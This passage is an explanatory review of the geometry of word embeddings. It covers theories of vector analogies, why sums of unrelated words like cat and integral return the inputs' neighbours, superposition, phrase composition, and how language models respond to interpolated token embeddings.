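where ν is the squared length of I divided by that of F. By this formula, a cosine of 0.2 means that the interaction is about two thirds as strong as the concept itself, and a cosine of 0.3 means a little over half. In Yang and colleagues' network, the offsets become exactly parallel by the end of training if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. Separate labels for shape and colour meet this requirement, but ordinary text gives no such guarantee.

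Ambiguous words are another source of error. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*", which makes sense to a reader but is unlikely to work with vectors because all four words have several meanings. A word's vector mixes the contexts of all its meanings, including those irrelevant to the analogy.

The arithmetic also works less well for rare word pairs, because their PMI values are unreliable and training fits them less closely. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' skip-gram vectors, accuracy was 95% for common capitals, where the median pair occurred together about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, and 9% for currencies, where the median pair occurred together 19 times. Frequency is only part of the explanation, since American cities and their states occurred together over 20 times as often as adjectives and their comparatives but had lower accuracy.

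### Earlier theories and their disputed assumptions

Levy and Goldberg's result is exact only for vectors with very many dimensions. Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why it also works with a few hundred dimensions. They modelled writing as a random walk, in which a vector for the current topic drifts slowly through the space and each word appears with a probability proportional to e^(topic · word). In this model, if the word vectors point evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors is approximately proportional to the words' PMI.

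They assumed the ratio condition and asked why errors do not ruin the analogies. When they trained vectors to match PMI, the dot products were off by 17% on average, more than the typical gap between the best answer to an analogy and the runner-up. An offset has only a few hundred coordinates but must satisfy one equation for each of the 68,430 words in their vocabulary. They argue that fitting so few coordinates to so many equations averages out most of the noise. The relative error falls to roughly √(d/n) of its original size for d dimensions and n words, or about one fifteenth with 300 dimensions.

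The disputed assumption is that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues found some support for it in their own vectors. For 1,000 random topic directions, the sum of e^(topic · word) over all words mostly stayed within 10% of its average. But an even spread would also make all the patterns in the PMI table equally strong, and Korchinski and colleagues found that the strengths vary widely. In *What the Vec?*, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales proved that no row of a PMI table can be all positive or all negative, which also rules out an even spread.

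Arora and colleagues also assume that a word has the same vector whether it is the middle word or a neighbour. This would require a PMI table without patterns of negative strength, but Allen and colleagues point out that real tables have such patterns.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to do without the even spread. They defined a modified PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and showed that under their assumptions it determines the distance between two word vectors. An analogy then holds exactly if opposite sides of the parallelogram have equal csPMI and the four words lie in one plane. In Wikipedia, relations whose word pairs had more uniform csPMI values did have higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between variance and accuracy across 14 relations. The predicted link between csPMI and squared distance was only moderate, with a correlation of 0.50.

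Their proof assumes that the fit to the table is perfect, that every word is equally likely to recur near itself, and that the neighbour vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors. The last assumption again conflicts with the negative patterns in real tables. Fournier and Dunbar also doubt that the four words lie in a plane, because real offsets are far from parallel.

Arora and colleagues' theory predicts that frequent words have longer vectors, while Ethayarajh and colleagues' theory predicts that they have shorter ones. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between log frequency and squared length, but they measured it in vectors trained with a formula from their own theory, so the result does not show which prediction is right for word2vec.

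Allen and Hospedales based their explanation on paraphrase. *King* paraphrases the pair {*man*, *royal*} if each word is as likely to appear near *king* as near *man* and *royal* together. Adding the PMI values of two words gives the PMI of the pair, apart from a correction for how the two words depend on each other. Allen (2022) derives this step by step in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. So king − man + woman is close to *queen* if {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*man*, *queen*} and the corrections roughly cancel.

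This derivation doesn't require an even spread, but it explains real analogies only if the paraphrases exist. Fournier and Dunbar looked for them in the Wikipedia text they had used to train their vectors. Only 16% of the required pairs, such as *king* and *woman*, appeared within the same five-word window, yet the vectors solved analogies about as well as usual. For each pair that did appear, they ranked up to 100 million other pairs by how well each paraphrased it. The correct pair's average rank was in the millions for nearly every relation.

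Allen and Hospedales assumed a text and window large enough for all such pairs to occur, but word2vec evidently works without them. The attribute model avoids this problem because it uses only the co-occurrences of two words at a time.

### The order in which vectors acquire features

The strength of a pattern also affects when the vectors acquire it. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that word2vec training is approximately the same as fitting vectors to a table with the entries

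2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the result. The entries are close to PMI for words that occur together about as often as chance predicts. Even at 2.7 times chance, the entry is 0.92 and the PMI is 0.99. Unlike PMI, the entries stay between −2 and 2, even for words that never occur together.

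Training starts with very small vectors. The part of the table that they already reproduce for a given pattern then grows at a rate proportional to

size × (strength − size)

This growth is exponential at first, and faster for stronger patterns. A strong pattern can therefore be almost complete while a weaker one is still close to zero, so the vectors acquire features one after another. In the attribute model, if royalty is a stronger attribute than gender, *king* moves away from *man* before it moves away from *queen*.

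The order in which the patterns develop depends on how errors are weighted during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a weighting that makes all the patterns develop at the same time in a simplified model of next-word prediction.

### Months form a circle

The step from one month to the next, like the relation between opposites, cannot be a constant offset. Twelve steps from January lead back to January, so a constant offset would have to be zero.

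Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They proved that the patterns in such a table are waves that repeat over the year. The two strongest give month number m the coordinates

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

multiplied by a common factor. These are the points of a circle, with the months in calendar order. Weaker patterns complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples in further dimensions.

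On this circle, the step from January to February is perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August. Vector arithmetic therefore gives wrong answers. For "*January* is to *February* as *July* is to what?", using only the two main dimensions, the arithmetic gives a point whose nearest month is *June*, not *August*.

The circle appeared in vectors made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The researchers left *May* out when calculating the main dimensions, because the verb *may* distorts its vector. The months also form a circle in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and *May* is in the correct position there when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

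Like the analogies, the circle remains when the most obvious data is removed. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as *ski*, *beach* and *hurricane* are more common near some months than others. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, were not.

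Years do not repeat, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. In the Wikipedia vectors, the years from 1700 to 2020 follow such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which unusually many articles discuss. Since the curve bends, the step from one decade to the next gradually changes direction.

Neither yes-or-no attributes nor waves explain hierarchies, such as the one from *animal* to *bird* to *sparrow*. Researchers have also found regular geometric arrangements for hierarchies in language models, but Karkada and colleagues say these are still unexplained.

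## What do you get when you add cat and integral?

The analogies so far combined related words. *Cat* and *integral* have almost nothing in common, but a program can still add their vectors, and simple arithmetic predicts what a nearest-neighbour lookup on the sum will return.

### The sum in numbers

Suppose that both vectors have length 1 and that the cosine between them is 0.05. The cosines in this example are illustrative, not measurements. The squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.1, so its length is 1.45. For any word x of length 1,

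cosine(x, sum) = [cosine(x, cat) + cosine(x, integral)] / 1.45

For *cat* itself this is (1 + 0.05)/1.45 = 0.72, and *integral* has the same value. The last column of the table shows what happens if the vector for *cat* is three times as long as the one for *integral*.

| Word | Cosine with *cat* | Cosine with *integral* | Cosine with the sum | Cosine with the sum if *cat* is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
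| cat | 1 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| integral | 0.05 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| kitten | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| calculus | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| a word moderately related to both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

When the two vectors have equal length, the lookup returns *cat* and *integral* first, then their neighbours, merged into one list. A word moderately related to both ranks lower. To rank above *kitten*, its cosines with the two inputs would have to add up to more than 0.81, and to rank above the inputs themselves, more than 1.05. Few words, if any, are that close to both.

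*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) describes the same pattern in actual word vectors. The average of two word vectors is almost always closer to those two words than to any other, because the vocabulary is so small compared with the space around it.

If the vector for *cat* is three times as long as the one for *integral*, it dominates the sum, as *digital* did with *cherry*. *Kitten* then ranks far above *integral*, even though *integral* is part of the sum.

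Cosines between unrelated words can also be well above 0.05. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. If the cosine between *cat* and *integral* were 0.3, their sum would have a cosine of 0.81 with each, but the higher cosine would not make the sum more meaningful.

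When the two words are related, the lookup can return a word whose meaning lies between them. For example, Summers-Stay and colleagues note that the average of *astronomer* and *physicist* is typically close to *astrophysicist*. Suppose the two inputs have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and 0.75 with *astrophysicist*. Their sum then has a cosine of 0.89 with each input and 0.84 with *astrophysicist*, so *astrophysicist* is likely to rank first once the program excludes the inputs.

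Adding more words also helps. When Summers-Stay and colleagues averaged the vectors of 90 fruits, the nearest word was *fruit*. To see why, suppose that n fruits all have a cosine of c with each other and g with *fruit*. The dot product of the sum is 1 + (n − 1)c with each fruit and ng with *fruit*, so *fruit* is nearest if

g > c + (1 − c)/n

With c = 0.4 and g = 0.55, the sum of two fruit vectors is still closer to each of the two fruits than to *fruit*, since g would have to exceed 0.7 to reverse this. With five or more fruits, the sum is closer to *fruit* than to any of them, because each fruit's distinctive features are added only once, while every fruit adds to the similarity with *fruit*.

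### Why no word lies at the sum

In the attribute model, *king* is B + R − F and *woman* is B − R + F, where B is the same for all words, R stands for royal and F for female. Their average is B, which has zero for both attributes. But every word in the model has +1 or −1 for each attribute, so no word lies at B. Their sum is 2B, which points in the same direction.

An analogy such as *king* − *man* + *woman* avoids this problem. Its coefficients (1, −1 and 1) add up to 1, so B appears once in the result, as it does in any word, and the attribute values match those of *queen*. The coefficients of an average, ½ and ½, also add up to 1, but the average is zero on every attribute where the two words differ. *Cat* and *integral* presumably differ on many attributes and agree only on general ones, such as being nouns.

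In the model's complete vocabulary, the inputs would tie with other words for nearest. *King*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, for example, are all equally far from B. If *cat* and *integral* differed on ten attributes, 1,024 words would tie, one for each way of filling in the ten zeros, including words for various kinds of mathematical animal. English lacks nearly all of these words, so the nearest ones that exist are the inputs and their neighbours.

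A point in embedding space that has no word may still be a sensible place for one. If the vocabulary has no vector for the nashi, a fruit with the flavour of a pear and the crunchiness of an apple, Summers-Stay and colleagues suggest representing it by the average of *apple* and *pear*. They admit that this guess can be wrong, since something between two things may have properties that neither has. For *cat* and *integral*, it isn't clear what the missing word would mean.

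### Contexts that suit both words

In their work on skip-gram, Mikolov and colleagues gave the example of *Vietnam* + *capital*, whose sum is close to *Hanoi*. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, explain such results by defining a paraphrase of two words as a vector that predicts the same neighbours as the two words together. In the skip-gram model, the probability of a neighbour x given both words is

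p(x | Vietnam, capital) ∝ p(x | Vietnam) × p(x | capital) / p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by p(x) shows that the ratios to chance multiply. Suppose that *embassy* is five times as likely as chance near *Vietnam* and four times as likely near *capital*. Leaving aside the constant of proportionality, its ratio for the pair is then 20. If *rice* is eight times as likely as chance near *Vietnam* but only a quarter as likely near *capital*, its ratio is 2. The pair therefore favours contexts that suit both words, like the AND of logic.

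Adding the vectors has the same effect, because their dot products approximate PMI and adding logarithms multiplies the ratios. But Gittens and colleagues proved that the sum is an exact paraphrase only if all words are equally frequent. Otherwise, finding the paraphrase means solving a system of nonlinear equations. In real text, the hundredth most common word is roughly a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. In *Additive Compositionality of Word Vectors*, Seonwoo, Park and colleagues (2019) replaced the assumption of equal frequencies with more realistic conditions and built a new model that meets them.

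*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) instead corrects the vectors after training, by subtracting the frequency-weighted average word vector from each one. This brings the dot products closer to PMI, which word2vec and GloVe match only up to additional terms. The attribute model suggests another reason the subtraction should help, since a sum of two word vectors contains B twice and a single word vector contains it once.

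To test the correction, they trained vectors for phrases such as *card game* as if each were a single word, then ranked each phrase by counting how many words were at least as close to the sum (here, *card* + *game*) as the phrase's own vector was. With the correction, 1.7 times as many phrases ranked in the top ten with skip-gram, and 3.5 times as many ranked in the top 100 with GloVe.

Sums that should give a single word did much worse. Naito and colleagues turned ten relations from the BATS analogy test into sums such as *Thailand* + *capital* = *Bangkok*. They scored each sum as one divided by the correct word's rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. The average score was 0.03 for skip-gram and 0.07 for GloVe, and no correction raised either above 0.08. A correct word that always ranked 13th would score about 0.08, so *Vietnam* + *capital* is an unusually successful example.

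For *cat* and *integral*, the AND interpretation mostly fails. If *purr* is 50 times as likely as chance near *cat*, the sum can exclude it only if *purr* is far less likely than chance near *integral*. Text provides little evidence of that, because *purr* and *integral* rarely appear together anyway. If their PMI is close to zero, the combined ratio for *cat* and *integral* stays close to 50. The sum then keeps the contexts of both words, including those that suit only one of them.

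### A word with two meanings

Many words have unrelated meanings. A *tie* can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match, for example. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proved for a simple model of text that the vector of such a word is a weighted average of the vectors its meanings would have had as separate words:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ × v(tie₁) + α₂ × v(tie₂) + …

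Each weight α is the share of the word's occurrences in which it has that meaning. In the model, one fixed linear transformation turns the average vector of a word's surroundings into the vector of the word. If 70% of the occurrences of *tie* are about clothing, then 70% of its surroundings are too, and they contribute to the average with a weight of 0.7.

They tested the formula by merging words. After training vectors on Wikipedia, they picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a new one, as if every *cat* and every *integral* had become *catintegral*. They then trained vectors for the new words, kept the other vectors fixed, and compared the results with the weighted sums of the original pairs. The table gives the average cosines for GloVe and for a training formula of their own:

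| Pairs merged | GloVe | Arora and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Merging 30,000 pairs replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, so most of the words around a merged word were also merged. Word2vec, trained from scratch on the altered text, gave cosines between 0.86 and 0.92.

Naito and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 merged words, but kept a copy of the original text alongside the altered one. The average cosine was 0.94 for skip-gram and 0.91 for GloVe. The merged word was almost always the nearest of about two million words when the two original words were excluded.

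This is the best evidence that *cat* + *integral* can mean something. The word pairs were random, so most were presumably as unrelated as *cat* and *integral*. The weighted sum of the vectors for *cat* and *integral* is close to the vector that training would produce for a word that means *cat* in some texts and *integral* in others.

The result depends on the weights, however. If *cat* is nine times as frequent as *integral* and both vectors have length 1, the weighted sum has a cosine of 0.99 with *cat* and only 0.16 with *integral*. An unweighted sum represents a word with two equally common meanings.

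Real words fit the formula less well than merged ones. Naito and colleagues tested words with several meanings, such as *case* (a box or an instance), and general terms for more specific words, such as *electronics* for *computer* and *phone*. The cosine between a word and its weighted sum averaged 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the vectors and the word list, compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for a randomly chosen word. For *computer* and *phone*, the ten nearest words were *computers*, *software*, *technology*, *internet*, *computing*, *devices*, *electronics*, *device*, *information* and *user*. Several of these are just neighbours of *computer*, though Naito and colleagues see them as abstractions from the two words.

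The sum of two word vectors can represent both "cat and integral" and "cat or integral". If the two words are equally frequent, the vector for "and" is their sum and the vector for "or" is their average, which differ only in length. If a third word is four times as likely as chance to appear near each of them, the sum predicts 16 times as likely as chance and the average predicts four times. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a nearest-neighbour lookup gives the same list for both.

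The average is also only an approximation to OR. If *purr* is 50 times as likely as chance near *cat* and as likely as chance near *integral*, it is 25.5 times as likely as chance near an equal mixture of the two. Averaging the vectors instead averages the logarithms of these ratios, which gives √50, or about 7. The approximation is good only when the ratios are close to 1.

### Superposition

Storing several concepts as a sum in one vector is called superposition. If the vector for *tie* is a sum of its meanings, a program might be able to separate them. But infinitely many sets of vectors add up to *tie*, so the program needs further constraints.

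Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions such that every word is approximately a weighted sum of at most five of them. Since there are far fewer directions than words, many words share each direction. For *tie*, they found five directions, whose nearest words were about clothing (*trousers*, *blouse*), sports seasons (*season*, *teams*), match results (*scoreline*, *goalless*), electrical wiring (*wires*, *cables*) and opera singers (*operatic*, *soprano*). The opera direction is probably a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that such mistakes are common for a word's fifth direction and sometimes its fourth.

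They tested this on 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 meanings, each meaning described by eight related words. The program received a word and 20 meanings, some belonging to other words, and had to pick the right ones. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true meanings. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

### Recovering the words from their sum

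One can treat the sum as a list of the words added together, rather than giving it a single meaning. A program can recover the list if every word on it has a higher dot product with the sum than any word not on it.

The number of words such a list can hold depends on how much they interfere with each other. If each word vector has length 1 and points in a random direction in d dimensions, the dot product of two vectors is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its magnitude is typically about 1/√d, which is about 0.06 for 300 dimensions.

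Now add n of these vectors. The dot product of the sum with a word on the list is 1, from the word itself, plus n − 1 small random numbers. These partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about √((n − 1)/d). A word that isn't on the list has only random contributions, about √(n/d) in total. But in a vocabulary of V words, some will score much higher by chance, up to about √(2 ln V) times the typical size. The list is therefore readable only as long as

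√(n/d) × √(2 ln V) < 1

which means that n has to be less than d/(2 ln V). With 300 dimensions and 100,000 words, this gives about 13. The estimate is generous, because interference can also lower the scores of words on the list.

Actual word vectors do worse with this method. Using 300 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000, Summers-Stay and colleagues could recover only two words by looking for the nearest neighbours of the average. Words, unlike random vectors, have close neighbours. In the example above, *cat* adds 0.76 to the score of *kitten*, which puts it only 0.24 below a word on the list, before interference. With five words in the sum, the interference in each score is already about 0.12, which is often enough for a neighbour to score higher than a word on the list.

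Better methods look for a combination of words that accounts for the whole vector. One approach, which Summers-Stay and colleagues attribute to the neuroscientist Pentti Kanerva, is to find the nearest word, subtract its vector, and repeat the search with what is left. In *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, White, Togneri and colleagues (2016) also built a list of words step by step, starting from the sum of the word vectors in a whole sentence. They proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case quickly.

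Summers-Stay and colleagues used LASSO to look for a weighted sum of word vectors close to the given vector. LASSO penalises large weights, so most words get a weight of zero. Because the result depends on the strength of the penalty, they tried the full range of strengths, collected the words that appeared, kept the 300 with the highest weights, and solved the resulting equations exactly.

| Method | Words recovered |
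|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2 |
| LASSO with one penalty | 5 |
| LASSO with the full range of penalties | 36 |

This method also recovers the weights exactly, as long as the right words are among the 300. A single vector with 600 numbers was enough to store the list of 90 fruits.

Surprisingly, related words are easier to recover. With a vocabulary of 538,116 words, about 20 unrelated words could be recovered, compared with over 90 from the same part of the space, even though that part also contained words that were not on the list.

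Arora, Khodak and colleagues found something similar with film reviews in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (2018). They added up the word vectors of a review and tried to recover the words from the sum. Word vectors trained on product reviews needed only half as many dimensions as random vectors for near-perfect recovery. But the trained vectors did worse than random ones on collections of words picked at random.

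They explained this with a geometric condition. A method that allows only positive weights recovers the review's words exactly if some flat surface passes through all of their vectors and leaves every other word's vector on the same side as the origin. Words that occur together have similar vectors, which makes them easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary.

The condition also shows how recovery can fail. In the attribute model, *king* + *woman* and *queen* + *man* are the same vector, because the diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so no method could tell which pair was added. In actual word vectors, the offsets are far from parallel. This spoils many analogies, but it also makes the two sums different, which helps in recovering the words from their sum.

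The linear representation hypothesis assumes that language models use superposition in their activations. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula for random directions allows a sum of about 178 directions out of 100,000. A model could therefore have many more concepts than dimensions if only a small share of the concepts are active at once. This is an estimate of capacity, not evidence that models use it that way.

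### Phrases and human ratings

People usually add word vectors to represent phrases, because most phrases are too rare to have reliable vectors of their own. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) reports that about 16,000 words occur more than 200 times in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. These words could form 256 million pairs, but only 46,000 pairs of neighbouring words occur that often.

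Mitchell and Lapata extended their comparison of addition and multiplication in 2010, in an experiment described by Ganesalingam and Herbelot in *Composing distributions*. People rated the similarity of phrase pairs from 1 to 7. There were three types of phrase, with 36 pairs of each. Examples of the three types are *new information* and *further evidence*; *party official* and *opposition member*; and *write book* and *hear word*. Mitchell and Lapata then checked how well the cosines between the combined vectors matched the ratings. Multiplying the vectors position by position worked best for all three types.

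Their vectors recorded how strongly a word goes with each context, as in this example:

| | music | solution | economy | craft | reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| practical | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| difficulty | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

The product removes *music* and *reasonable*, which go with only one of the words, while the sum keeps them.

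This is not an objection to adding word2vec or GloVe vectors, because they approximate logarithms, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers. Multiplying the learned vectors would make little sense, since their individual coordinates have no clear interpretation. Rotating the whole space leaves all cosines between words unchanged and rotates their sums in the same way, but it does not do the same to their products.

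Naito and colleagues compared sums of learned word vectors with human ratings of whole sentences, using five collections of sentence pairs. With skip-gram vectors, the correlation between cosines and ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.62. Subtracting the weighted average raised the range to 0.55 to 0.70. Correlations were lower with GloVe, at 0.32 to 0.44 before the correction and 0.37 to 0.55 after it.

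Addition ignores word order, so *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* have the same sum. It also treats adjectives and nouns alike, although a *red ball* is a kind of ball, not a kind of red. In work that Ganesalingam and Herbelot review, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli represented each adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector. This method did better than both addition and multiplication.

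### A limit on the error

Tian and colleagues asked how far the average of two word vectors can be from the vector that the phrase itself would have with unlimited text. In their theory, entries are a function of co-occurrence probabilities, and the vectors have a typical length of 1. Let π₁ be the share of the first word's occurrences that are not next to the second word, and π₂ the same share for the second word. Then, under their assumptions about language,

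distance ≤ √[½ (π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂)]

If the two words always occur together, the limit is zero. If half of each word's occurrences are next to the other, it is 0.61. The function has to rise steeply near zero and slowly after that, which is true of the logarithm but not of raw probabilities.

Some of the contexts of *tax* and *rate* come from the phrase *tax rate*, and the rest come from elsewhere. Averaging the two word vectors keeps the part from the phrase at full strength. The other parts have little to do with each other, so they partly cancel.

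Tian and colleagues conclude that addition is a reasonable way to represent phrases that do not appear in the available text, but the limit is weak for such phrases. If two words are hardly ever next to each other, as with *cat* and *integral*, both shares are close to 1 and the limit is close to 1.22. We would expect the same distance if the average were unrelated to the phrase. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71, and its distance from a third vector of length 1, perpendicular to both, is √(0.5 + 1), or 1.22.

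Even a vector of zeros would be only 1 away from the phrase's vector. If both shares are equal, the formula guarantees a smaller distance only when more than about 18% of each word's occurrences are next to the other word. Addition may still work well for other phrases, but the formula does not show this.

### Compound words

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested addition on 8,956 compound words, such as *bookstore* and *toothache*. They used three text-embedding models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the older language model BERT. The vectors were the models' outputs for each compound and each of its parts, not word vectors or token embeddings.

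The table shows the average cosine between the compound's own vector and the one calculated from its parts. Ridge regression uses examples to fit a linear formula for combining the two parts' vectors. The last column shows how clearly the cosines for addition differ from those between random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Addition | Ridge regression | Multiplication | Difference from random pairs (addition) |
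|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 | −0.61 | 0.29 |

Addition did almost as well as the learned formula for the three newer models. BERT had the highest cosines for addition but the smallest difference from random pairs, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar to each other. OpenAI's model had the lowest cosines, but they stood out from random pairs as clearly as Google's. A cosine of 0.89 from one model can therefore be weaker evidence that addition works than a cosine of 0.61 from another.

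Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as *zoodough*, *hemnut* and *widowrise*, by randomly combining parts of existing ones. With Mistral's model, addition reached an average cosine of 0.86 for these, about the same as for real compounds. They conclude that models combine words this way because of their architecture, not their training data.

The result suggests that a text-embedding model would place *catintegral* near *cat* + *integral*, even though no one has used the word. But this may be only because the model splits a made-up compound such as *zoodough* into *zoo* and *dough*, and so computes its vector from much the same tokens as the vectors of its parts. No people rated the made-up compounds, so the high cosines show that the vector for an unfamiliar compound is close to a sum, but not that the sum matches what a reader would take the word to mean.

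## What does a language model make of a mixture of two words?

The compound-word experiments compared a sum with another vector. The experiments below instead put the mixture itself into a language model in place of a word. In most of them, it is a weighted average of two token embeddings, such as

mixture = (1 − t) × apples + t × bananas

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = ½, layer normalisation makes the mixture equivalent to the sum for the first layer.

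### From apples to bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, ran this test on six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral. They wrote prompts with a gap, marked here as ★, and filled it with mixtures of *apples* and *bananas*.

Llama 3's answer to "Are ★ red?" moved gradually from yes to no as the share of *bananas* grew, while its answer to "Are ★ a fruit?" stayed yes throughout. For the prompt "The most common colour for ★ is", Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral answered *green* near the middle of the path, as did Gemma 2 to some extent.

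To check whether the mixture had landed on the embedding of a third word, such as another fruit, the researchers used the prompt "Repeat the word ★". The only likely answers were tokens related to apples and bananas, so there was no sign of a third word.

Mixtures of *cats* and *dogs* gave similar results. The models treated every mixture as an animal, but their answer to "Do ★ meow?" depended on the proportions. The researchers also mixed *water* with *juice*, and the logical operator AND with OR. They describe the mixed operators as "fuzzy", though the models often got even ordinary AND and OR wrong.

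A larger test used 50 pairs of things with something in common and four yes-or-no questions for each pair. One question concerned a property of both things, one a property of neither, and two a property of only one. The test then moved from one word to the other in 40 steps. Only about 59% of the combinations of question and model were usable, because the two versions of a question, one for each word, had to have the same number of tokens.

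Marro and colleagues conclude that models assign a meaning to these mixtures. In their interpretation, some of the models encode knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

### Is there really a fruit in between?

The gradual change from yes to no is weak evidence that the mixtures mean something. A language model is a continuous function of its input vectors, so if the probability of "yes" is high for *apples* and low for *bananas*, that probability has to pass through every value in between as the input moves from one to the other, even if the mixtures mean nothing.

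The change is also fairly abrupt. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope of each curve by the curve's total height. If the whole path has length 1, a steady change scores 1 and a jump within a single step scores about 40. The average score was 6.2, and models ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3. For an S-shaped curve, a score of 6.2 means most of the change happens within about a fifth of the path.

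The answer *green* has a simpler explanation too. Many apples are green, and so are unripe bananas. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities (the figures are made up):

| | red | green | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| bananas | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

*Green* is the most probable answer in the middle, although its probability never changes. An answer that is clearly more probable for the mixture than for either word would be better evidence for a fruit in between.

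The yes-or-no questions provide some evidence of this kind. For 21% of them, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point on the path was at least five percentage points outside the range set by the two original words. The share was 32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues rightly say that simple interpolation can't explain this. But a complicated function can easily overshoot between two points, so these results don't show that the mixture has a meaning of its own. To show that, the unusual answers would also have to be consistent with each other, for example by describing the same imaginary fruit across many questions.

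All 50 pairs also share a category. If *apples* and *bananas* both lead to "yes, a fruit", it isn't surprising that their mixtures do too. The experiment provides no evidence about pairs that don't share a category, such as *cat* and *integral*.

### Between unrelated words

An experiment from 2024 does cover unrelated words. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins used GPT-J, an older open model, and ten tokens: *London*, *transistor*, *broccoli*, *Laos*, *purple*, *radio*, *laundry*, *DNA*, *thief* and *trumpet*. Watkins divided the line between each of the 45 pairs into ten steps and had the model complete the sentence "A typical definition of ★ would be". On the way from *transistor* to *broccoli*, the definitions included the following:

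| Share of *broccoli* | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | a device that has a source, a drain, and a gate |
| 30% | a device that has a collector, an emitter, and a base |
| 50% | a small, low-power, low-cost, high-density, high-frequency, high-gain, low-noise |
| 60% | a vegetable that is a member of the cabbage family |
| 100% | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |

For most pairs, the definition became vague or circular, then switched to the other word about halfway. Watkins looked more closely at several of the borders, including the one between *broccoli* and *transistor*, and found them sharp, with no blend of the two meanings in between.

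There were a few exceptions. GPT-J described a mixture of *Laos* and *trumpet* as an instrument of the trumpet family used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and a mixture of *purple* and *trumpet* as a large flower with a trumpet-shaped, usually red or purple corolla. Both combinations are sensible, but the words in each pair have an obvious connection, since countries have music and flowers have colours and shapes.

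In other cases the definition of the midpoint had nothing to do with either word. The model defined the point halfway between *London* and *radio* as "a place where people gather to drink alcohol and socialize", and the point halfway between *transistor* and *purple* as a master of some art or craft. The midpoints were closer than the words to the centroid, the average of all token embeddings (about 0.7 away, compared with about 1), but this is not enough to explain the strange definitions. When Watkins moved each of the ten words straight towards the centroid, all of them still had recognisable definitions at a distance of about 0.7.

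The sharp borders are consistent with the gradual curves for *apples* and *bananas* because Marro and colleagues recorded probabilities, while Watkins always took the most probable token. If the probability of starting with "a device" falls slowly from 60% to 40%, the definition still changes all at once.

*Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) found a similar variety in the paths between two meanings of one word. It represented the meanings of an ambiguous word in BERT with pseudowords, which are input vectors that belong to no token. Some paths had a sharp border between the meanings, while others had a middle region where BERT's predictions mixed the two or fitted neither.

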